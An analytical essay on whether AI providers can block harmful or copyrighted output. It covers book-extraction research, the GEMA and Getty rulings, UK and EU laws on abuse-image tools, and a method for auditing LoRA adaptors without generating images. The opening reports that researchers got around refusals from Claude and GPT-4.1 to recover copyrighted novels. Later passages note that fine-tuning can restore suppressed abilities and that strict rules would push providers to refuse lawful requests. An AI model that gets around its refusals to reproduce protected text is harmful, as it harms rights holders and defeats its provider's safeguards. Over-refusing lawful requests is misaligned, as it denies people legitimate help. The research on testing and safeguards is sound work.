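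In their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, researchers recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked. The researchers had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 stopped for good at the end of the first chapter. The Gemini run cost about $2.44 and the Claude run about $120, which makes this an impractical way to pirate a novel.

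*Harry Potter* is an extreme case, since most runs recovered 10% or less of a book. The settings also differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the four companies' safeguards, and all four models have since been superseded. Still, the results show that a hosted service can output most of a famous book even though its provider can check every answer. A provider with a copy of the book could have recognised these answers because they were nearly identical to its text.

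Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their procedure still worked on some of the systems then. A search company that took three months to act on a proper copyright notice would probably lose its protection under US law. The researchers' warning was not such a notice, and stopping a model from reciting a book takes more work than deleting a link. But the delay suggests AI companies had no comparable routine for this kind of complaint.

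### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

If a memorised work counts as a copy inside the model's weights, the copyright owner may be able to object to the model itself. Otherwise, the owner can object only to how the developer trained the model or to what it produces. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether memorised works count as copies, within a week of each other in November 2025.

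In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Before suing, its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. ChatGPT's answers closely followed the originals, with some changes. The lawyers had made sure ChatGPT wasn't searching the web, so the words must have come from the model.

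On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are copies under German law, because the weights fix the work in physical form and a user can make it readable again (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA did not have to identify a separate record inside the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, since simple questions had been enough to obtain them. It left open the possibility that a user who deliberately provokes such an answer could be responsible instead.

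The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics without permission, both in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Yet the court recorded in its statement of facts that researchers have found no complete way to prevent such output for every kind of prompt. A filter could help OpenAI comply with the part of the order about answers, but it would leave the copies in the model. OpenAI could also buy a licence for the lyrics, but a company whose model produces abuse images does not have that option.

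The English High Court reached the opposite result on 4 November in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). The picture agency Getty argued, among other things, that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had imported it into Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this. She found that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

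According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making its weights would have broken copyright law. Getty had not claimed that the model contained copies of its works. In the Munich case, ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to a plain question. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The findings of Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a model can contain one work and not another, so neither ruling settles what is true of models in general.

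The Munich court has since extended its view to music. On 31 July 2026 it ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates songs, and ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court compared memorisation to JPEG and MP3 compression, which also loses some detail, according to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter. The article calls this a direct contradiction of the English ruling.

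Higher courts may change either answer. OpenAI has appealed the 2025 ruling, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. OpenAI argues that its models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that someone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026). Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

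### A copy that nobody can find

The comparison with an MP3 file is misleading about deletion, though it may be right about copying. Deleting one MP3 file from a collection doesn't affect the other songs, but a memorised song has no file of its own, and the weights that reproduce it also help the model with other music. The Munich court did not need to know where in the model the lyrics were, because it only had to decide whether OpenAI had copied them. An engineer removing them needs to know which weights to change and what else those weights do.

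Google scanned whole books to build the database for its book search, and in 2015 a US appeals court accepted this as fair use, partly because users see only short extracts. Like Llama 3.1 70B, the database contains nearly complete copies of some copyrighted books. But Google can delete one book from the database without changing the rest. Google also decides how much of each book a user sees, while anyone who has downloaded Llama can try to get the whole text. Cooper and colleagues note that the judges rejected a warning about hackers stealing books from Google's database, but that a similar worry about models is harder to dismiss because people can recover some books from the model itself.

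Most of the content that lawmakers worry about isn't memorised. When someone asked Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the resulting image was not in any training data. The model combined what it had learned about bodies and clothing with the picture the user uploaded. No weight or group of weights stores that image, so it can't be located in the model.

### Checking before the request or after it

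A web page exists before anybody searches for it, so the search company can take its time checking it, and one decision covers every later search in which the page would have appeared. If a forbidden page would otherwise come up in 10,000 searches, a reviewer who spends five minutes examining it can prevent all 10,000 appearances. If a model generates 10,000 different pictures, each one needs its own decision, which at five minutes each would take a person more than 800 hours. An AI provider therefore has to leave nearly all of these decisions to software and accept its errors.

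Search companies also need classifiers to detect new abuse images, so the difference is partly one of degree. But once a search company has listed an abuse image, it can recognise that image in later searches, whereas an image generator produces a different picture for the next user.

Memorised text is easier to check for, because a provider can compare answers with the original. Looking only for exact matches isn't enough, since ChatGPT's versions of the nine songs differed from the originals in places. The measure that Ahmed and colleagues used also detects near copies, but it ignores any match shorter than 100 words. That limit is sensible for a novel, but many choruses are shorter, and the Munich order covers parts of the lyrics as well as complete songs. A lower limit would catch more choruses but also flag more ordinary phrases and legitimate quotations.

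### Who can block, and for how long

A search company and the provider of a hosted model both run their own service, so each can change what all its users see and can reverse a mistaken block the same day. A provider can also withdraw a model. By 29 November 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though Ahmed and colleagues don't say why, and the model was due to be replaced at some point anyway. Once a provider has withdrawn a hosted model completely, no user can get the text of *Harry Potter* from it.

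Llama 3.1 70B can still produce the content on any computer with a copy and enough power to run it. People downloaded it from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025, ten months after its release. Whoever has a copy decides whether to use a filter, and if the developer has suppressed some knowledge in the weights, a little fine-tuning may bring it back.

Removing a model from a repository is the closest equivalent to delisting. When Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in 2024, people could no longer get the model from the page where most would have looked first. Unlike delisting, the removal took away a copy as well as a link, because Hugging Face stores the files of the models it lists, while a search engine only links to pages that others host.

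Removing a model from a repository can achieve less than removing a link from a search engine. Dropping a link affects every later search, including searches by people who have visited the page before. A repository can refuse new downloads, but people who already have the model don't need to come back. If a hypothetical model has been downloaded a million times and gains 100,000 downloads a month, removing it prevents further downloads from that site but doesn't affect the first million. A repository should therefore act early, and the most useful time to test a model is before the site first offers it.

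Anyone with a copy can also upload it again. A repository could recognise an identical file by its hash, but even one step of fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Search companies have the same problem with pirated films and altered abuse images. To catch altered models, the repository would have to test what each one can produce, as the prototype from AI Forensics does with applications on Hugging Face. Testing the millions of models on the site would be a large task, although the most popular ones probably account for most of the use.

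Copyright law may give developers and repositories another reason to withdraw a model. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge found that offering the weights for download to people in Britain, who then downloaded them, counted as importing the model. This had no consequences for Stability because she did not consider the model an infringing copy. If the Court of Appeal decides that it is one, blocking downloads in Britain would be an obvious next demand. In the United States, Cooper and colleagues think a court could order the destruction of a model that counts as an infringing copy and isn't protected by fair use. But they see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones.

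### What over-blocking costs

If a search company delists the wrong page, readers can no longer find it through that search engine. The page stays online, other search engines may still show it, and its publisher can ask the company to restore the link. If a hosted model wrongly refuses a request, the user loses one answer, and the provider can correct the filter later.

Mistakes in the weights are harder to correct. When a developer removes knowledge of one subject, the model usually gets worse at related subjects too, for every user of that version. The developer may not find out for some time, because users see no message saying that something has been withheld. The provider of a hosted model can then return to the earlier version, but users of an open-weight model have to find and download the corrected version themselves.

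Even the narrowest kind of block can stop legitimate output. A rule against reciting long passages from the training data would protect J.K. Rowling's books, but it would also stop a model from quoting the King James Bible, *Frankenstein* or the standard text of a software licence. *Frankenstein* was one of the two public-domain books that Ahmed and colleagues recovered almost completely, and nobody has a legal claim against a chatbot that recites it. To tell the two cases apart, a provider needs to know the copyright status of each work in each country. Search companies avoid most of this work by waiting for rights holders to complain.

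### When an AI product works like a search engine

The comparison fits best when a chatbot searches the web before it answers, because its answer then depends on pages that the provider can exclude by URL. Ofcom already treats such chatbots as search services. GEMA's lawyers had to rule out web search in their tests because ChatGPT might otherwise have copied the lyrics from a website. The answer would have looked the same to the user, but OpenAI could have excluded the website from the search, whereas blocking lyrics stored in the weights requires a filter or a change to the model.

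Excluding a page from search does not remove what the model learned from it in training. A newspaper whose articles appear both on the web and in the training data may need a separate remedy for each. A provider may also be liable for what its chatbot writes even if the chatbot has a search function. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The opinion concerned news articles, for which an ordinary search result would show only a headline, a link and perhaps a sentence or two.

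Hosted services can also handle complaints much as search engines do. Getty originally claimed that some of Stable Diffusion's pictures copied its photographs, and it listed prompts that produced them. It dropped this claim after Stability blocked the prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Stability did not have to change the model to do this. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, blocking a limited number of prompts may not have been much of a victory for Getty. A user could presumably get similar pictures by rewording the request, just as someone looking for a delisted page can try other search terms.

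The block also can't have affected people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion and ran it themselves. The search comparison holds here because one company was able to act quickly on a specific complaint, but it holds only within that company's own service.

### What search engines can prove

One conclusion people draw from search engines is that AI companies can block content. This is largely correct for hosted services, because the provider controls the service, can compare answers with known works, and can keep improving its filters as people find gaps in them. It is also true, to a lesser extent, of repositories. But search engines mostly block material that somebody has already found, so their results can't be used to predict how well a block on newly generated pictures will work. The error rates of AI filters have to be measured separately.

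The search comparison does not support the other conclusion, that developers can make a model incapable of producing something, because search engines have never done anything equivalent. Delisting leaves the page online, so in the terms used for AI models it is suppression, and it comes with no guarantee. Lawmakers who want AI companies to do what search engines do are asking for blocking, which hosted services can provide. Removing the ability from the model would go beyond anything a search company has achieved.

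Some research on training data suggests that developers can make a model practically incapable of producing certain content. A model that has never seen a novel won't recite it, and specialised biology is hard to teach to a model trained without it. But neither this research nor the history of search engines shows developers how to make a model practically incapable of producing a picture that combines familiar things, such as a real person's face and a naked body.

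## What the law asks of providers and how compliance can be tested

If a law required every image generator to be incapable of producing such a picture, no developer of a general-purpose model could show that it complied. The newest British and European rules mostly require less. Some ban tools built for an illegal purpose, and others require providers to take reasonable precautions.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
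|---|---|---|
| Britain: tools for making CSAM | Nobody may make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made for this purpose | Still not in force in August 2026 |
| Britain: tools for making intimate images of people | Nobody may make or supply one, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent | 29 June 2026 |
| EU: AI systems that make CSAM or intimate images without consent | Nobody may market a system for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures | 2 December 2026 |
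| EU: right to erasure | A company must delete a person's data on request if certain grounds apply | 25 May 2018 |

Only the right to erasure demands a result, and that result is the deletion of data rather than the absence of some output.

### Tools made for abuse

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a model, a file that modifies a model, or a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

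The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. A general-purpose image model may be able to produce illegal pictures, but its developer made it for other uses. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, some of whom sell the results. The factsheet mentions a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The section itself does not exempt developers, so a court would have to reach the same reading from the words "made or adapted for use".

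Anyone can comply with this rule by not building such a tool, so compliance doesn't depend on a filter or on unlearning. For the same reason, the rule does little about an ordinary image generator with poor safeguards.

A website operator that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know the file was such a tool and removes it promptly on finding out. This protects model repositories much as American copyright law protects search engines. It also gives repository operators little reason to check the files they host, because an operator that never checks will rarely know that a file is such a tool.

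### All reasonable steps

The Act treats tools for making intimate images of people differently. Section 99 makes it an offence to make or supply a thing for use as a generator of such images, if a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that this is what the maker or supplier is doing. An app advertised as a way to undress people would clearly be covered. A general photo editor is a harder case, and the answer might depend on how its maker promotes it and what most users do with it.

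The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. The provider therefore has to produce the evidence, which makes sense because it knows what safeguards it built. The maximum sentence is three years, and managers who consented to or connived in the offence are also liable.

The section doesn't list the steps, but a court could compare the provider with its competitors. This defence would be difficult for a company whose product fulfilled plain requests that similar products refused, and much more likely to succeed if the company's filters failed against one unusually persistent user. A hosted service can meet such a standard without proving that its model can't produce the images.

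The developer of an open-weight model has to take reasonable steps before release, because it can't enforce any afterwards. These might include filtering the training data, testing how easily fine-tuning restores what the filtering removed, or keeping the weights private. A court may eventually have to decide whether publishing a capable model with a removable filter is enough.

### The European ban

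The EU added its ban to the AI Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, introduced a version in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar one.

Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes two kinds of prohibited system. The first is intended to generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate material. In the second, such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safety measures in place. This is the law firm's wording, not the statute's. According to Agence Europe, the ban also covers people who use a system to make this content.

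The words "foreseeable and reproducible" matter because every general-purpose image model has some chance of producing something illegal. An illegal output that appears once in ten million requests is foreseeable but not reproducible, while one that appears on every fifth attempt is both. The summary gives no threshold between these extremes, so regulators and courts will have to set one.

Parliament's earlier draft exempted developers and users who had "effective safety measures", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*. Under a strict reading of "effective", a single failure could disqualify the measures. Under "reasonable and adequate", a provider can point to what it did and what else it could have done, although "adequate" presumably still requires the measures to work fairly well.

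For intimate images, an agreed recital quoted by Agence Europe limits the ban to realistic depictions of intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. Many of the pictures that users made with Grok showed people in underwear or bikinis, and most of those would probably fall outside the ban.

It is also unclear what the ban requires of a developer who publishes only a model's weights, because the ban applies to AI systems and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the final deal, that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when somebody else misuses or jailbreaks their system. It wanted lawmakers to consider further protection for open-source developers who take reasonable precautions.

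In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a later joint position, several civil-society groups accept that the harms are real but complain that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions. They also point out that companies can still export systems prohibited within the EU. Separately, EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to extend child-abuse offences to AI-generated material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

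### Grok under the older rules

None of these bans applied yet when users posted large numbers of Grok's pictures on X in the winter of 2025–26. EUobserver reported that the European Commission told reporters on 5 January 2026 that it was closely examining the images. The Commission was starting an inquiry and had not found at that point that X or xAI had broken the law.

The Commission's main instrument was the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms such as X to reduce the risks their services create and to remove illegal content once they know about it. The Commission can order changes to a feature and impose fines of up to 6% of global turnover. Guido Noto La Diega, a professor of technology law, told EUobserver that a feature which "predictably sexualises minors" would breach this duty. His legal opinion was conditional, and the standard he applied was predictable failure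 rather than any failure.

### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. A developer can delete the data from a training set, but if the weights also hold it, only retraining would erase it completely. Whether the right extends to the weights depends on whether they contain personal data. Courts in Munich and London disagreed on a similar question about copyright.

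Lawmakers may respond to a duty that is too hard to meet by allowing exceptions. According to EDRi, the EU's planned Data Omnibus could allow them for sensitive data in AI development, such as information about a person's health or religion, including where a company considers removing the data from a dataset impossible or disproportionately difficult. EDRi objects that this would make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The exceptions would also weaken the incentive to keep such data out from the start, when removal is still easy.

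### The Internet Watch Foundation's demand

The IWF identified 6,310 illegal AI-made images between January and June 2026, according to Digital Trends (2026), which cites The Guardian. It identified just over 4,500 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate in 2026 was about 2.8 times as high. Most of the images showed girls, and most of the children appeared to be between 7 and 13.

The government's factsheet also gives the IWF's count of AI-generated videos, which was 3,443 in 2025. The stated increase of 26,385% implies that the IWF found only 13 the year before. The UK government explains in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that an IWF "report" refers to a web page that may contain one or many images, so counts of reports and counts of images are not comparable.

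All these figures depend on where analysts look, and they can't measure how much material stays on private computers. A count of images also doesn't distinguish those from hosted services from those made with downloaded models, and the two sources need different remedies.

Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, wants binding laws that make companies build safer models from the start, and says they must "build tools which cannot be abused this way". Taken literally, the demand for tools that cannot be abused rules out any general-purpose image model that can draw both children and naked adults, since no known method reliably stops a model from combining the two. Building safer models is achievable, because developers can filter data, test models and add safeguards before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "nothing is off the table", but the government had not announced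 an AI bill.

### When the test is a crime

A provider that claims to have taken reasonable steps needs evidence that those steps work. Developers normally test this by asking a model for forbidden content and counting how often it complies. Testing for CSAM this way is illegal in many places. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate such material is unlawful in the United States whatever the tester's intent, and even if the attempt fails.

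In Britain too, companies are legally blocked from testing whether an AI can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or face significant legal risk if they try, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Developers therefore can't tell when their safeguards fail. Showing that failures are rare takes a great many test requests, and even the first could be an offence.

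The problem grew on 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force offences of creating an intimate image of an adult with AI or similar tools, or asking someone else to create one. A tester can presumably avoid committing these offences by using a picture of a person who doesn't exist, as AI Forensics did when it tested image-editing models. That doesn't work for CSAM, because British law also covers realistic images of invented children.

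Even where testing is legal, someone may have to look at the results. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list trauma among the risks to testers. They also note that no public benchmark exists for checking a filter against abuse material, and that most organisations lack access to the data needed to build an accurate one.

### Authorised testers

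In Britain, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to create a defence for selected organisations to carry out tests that would otherwise be a crime. It covers tests of whether somebody made a tool to produce illegal material and of whether an ordinary tool can be used to produce it.

The section doesn't authorise anyone by itself. The minister must first make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve, and then authorise each tester. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions. In November 2025, when the government had only proposed the change, Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* quoted the IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, as saying the change could be "a vital step" towards making products safe before release.

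Authorised testing would give regulators and courts measured failure rates, at least for the requests the testers tried. But the power permits testing without requiring it, and a British authorisation wouldn't protect a company's staff in California from American law.

### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers without authorisation can test a harmless concept that poses a similar technical problem. Creţu and colleagues, for example, used the concept of a child wearing glasses. Kale and colleagues recommend such stand-ins for studying how well incomplete data cleaning works. Anyone can repeat such a test and publish the pictures.

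A test with a harmless stand-in can give good evidence that a general approach fails. If a model still draws the harmless combination after its developer has filtered the data, there is little reason to think it could never draw a worse one. If the model doesn't draw the harmless combination, that is weaker evidence that the approach works, because offenders use wording that researchers may not know and will try much harder than a volunteer trying to generate a picture with glasses. A stand-in also can't test a filter trained to recognise abuse, because the filter should let the harmless picture through.

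### An audit that generates nothing

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include staff of Thorn, avoid producing pictures altogether. They examine adaptors, small files that people use to specialise an image model. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes separately. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

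W + B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B and A with a width of 32 hold 64,000 between them. Adaptors are therefore easy to make and share. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of thousands of new ones in a single month for one site, CivitAI.

Their method, Gaussian probing, starts the adapted model from random noise without a prompt and records its internal activations as it removes the noise. It stops before there is a picture. Let H_t(Δ, ν) be the activations at step t when the model with adaptor Δ starts from noise ν. The adaptor's signature is

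Φ(Δ) = average over many noise samples ν of [(1/T) × the sum of H_t(Δ, ν) over all T steps]

A simple classifier then compares this signature with those of adaptors whose purpose is known. Fine-tuning on one kind of picture tends to shift a model's activations in a recognisable direction, even when no one has asked the model for such a picture, and the method relies on this shift.

An earlier image-free method needed some pictures of the target concept, which would be illegal here. The researchers chose not to optimise the noise samples to improve detection, because the search might move towards abuse images and count as intent to make them.

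The researchers first trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography to check that Gaussian probing recognised content. A simpler classifier that read the raw weights sometimes did better, but it partly relied on recognising which dataset an adaptor came from. The researchers also disguised adaptors from CivitAI by altering a superficial property of their weights without changing their behaviour. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random adult adaptor above a random harmless one. With the disguise, the raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

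Finally, they tested adaptors made for CSAM, which stayed with authorised organisations throughout. The method identified all of them. The last column below gives the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n adaptors.

| Base model | Abuse adaptors tested | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0 | 15% |
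| Second | 34 | 0 | 8% |
| Third | 74 | 0 | 4% |

This calculation assumes that the tested adaptors resemble those a website will encounter, and offenders who know about the audit may try to evade it. The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying such adaptors. The paper presents the results only as evidence that the groups can be told apart under these conditions, and does not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

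The headline figure also leaves out false alarms. For one base model, the audit wrongly labelled 4.21% of the harmless adaptors as made for CSAM, while for the other two the share was below 1%. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adaptors a month, of which 100 are made for CSAM. Even if the audit caught all 100, at the higher rate it would also flag about 4,200 harmless adaptors, so only one alert in 43 would be correct. At 1%, it would be one in 11. Staff couldn't check an alert by running the adaptor, because that might produce illegal pictures. They would have to rely on its description, other evidence about the uploader, or an authorised tester. Some of the apparent errors may be correct, because some of the adult adaptors that the method flagged may have been trained partly on abuse images.

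A second 2026 method, described in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examines an adaptor without running the model. It finds the direction in which each part of the adaptor changes the model most and combines these directions into a signature. The paper reports that the signature reveals what kind of subject an adaptor was trained on, across several datasets and base models. The method needs little computing power, which would make it easier for a large repository to check every upload.

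Both methods test for specialisation. Gaussian probing tests whether somebody fine-tuned an adaptor directly on a category of illegal content. Suriyakumar and colleagues exclude harmful abilities that come from combining adaptors or merging models, and they leave open whether anyone could assess a complete base model this way. The audit therefore suits Britain's offence of making or adapting a tool for abuse much better than it suits the IWF's demand. It can help find a model that an offender has modified, but it can't certify that a general-purpose model is unable to produce CSAM.

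### Strict duties or best efforts

Supporters of strict duties argue that a child whose face appears in an abuse image is harmed equally whether or not the company behind the model was careful. In their view, a duty to take reasonable steps can leave that child without a remedy, and it lets companies argue about what was reasonable when they know far more about their products than any court. Kale and colleagues add that probabilistic guarantees are not enough for CSAM found in training data. They call for exact unlearning, which would ensure that the images have no effect on the model's output.

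Even if perfect compliance is impossible, a law could make a company pay damages for every illegal image its service produces, whatever precautions it took. Manufacturers often face this kind of liability for defective products, though no one expects them to prevent every defect. If failures cost a company €1 million a year, it has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing them, and to withdraw a feature whose failures cost more than it earns.

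No provider of a general-purpose image model can rule out failures. If the law made any failure a crime, the only safe course would be to stop offering such a model or to restrict it as severely as OpenAI restricted GLIDE, which was trained without pictures of people. Some supporters of strict duties might accept that outcome, but they should defend it openly, because phrasing the ban as a safety requirement would hide it. Providers would also have a strong incentive to refuse lawful requests about children, including those from doctors and parents.

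Providers can meet best-effort duties today, and the standard for what is reasonable can rise as methods improve. But these duties can become a paperwork exercise, in which a provider installs a cheap filter, records that it has done so and never finds out how often the filter fails. For CSAM, "all reasonable steps" will mean little until somebody can legally measure the results, so the case for best-effort duties depends heavily on authorised testing.

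The choice also depends on how much control a provider keeps. Making the operator of a hosted service pay for failures isn't unreasonable, because the operator can correct them. The developer of an open-weight model can't correct them, and unlimited liability for what every later user does would probably end open releases by anyone unable to bear the risk, including universities and small companies. AlgorithmWatch's proposal avoids this, but it would give developers little reason to build lasting safeguards if it protected them regardless of how easily others could remove those safeguards. Requiring developers to test before release how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands would be more demanding, and they could do this with existing methods, at least for content they can legally test.
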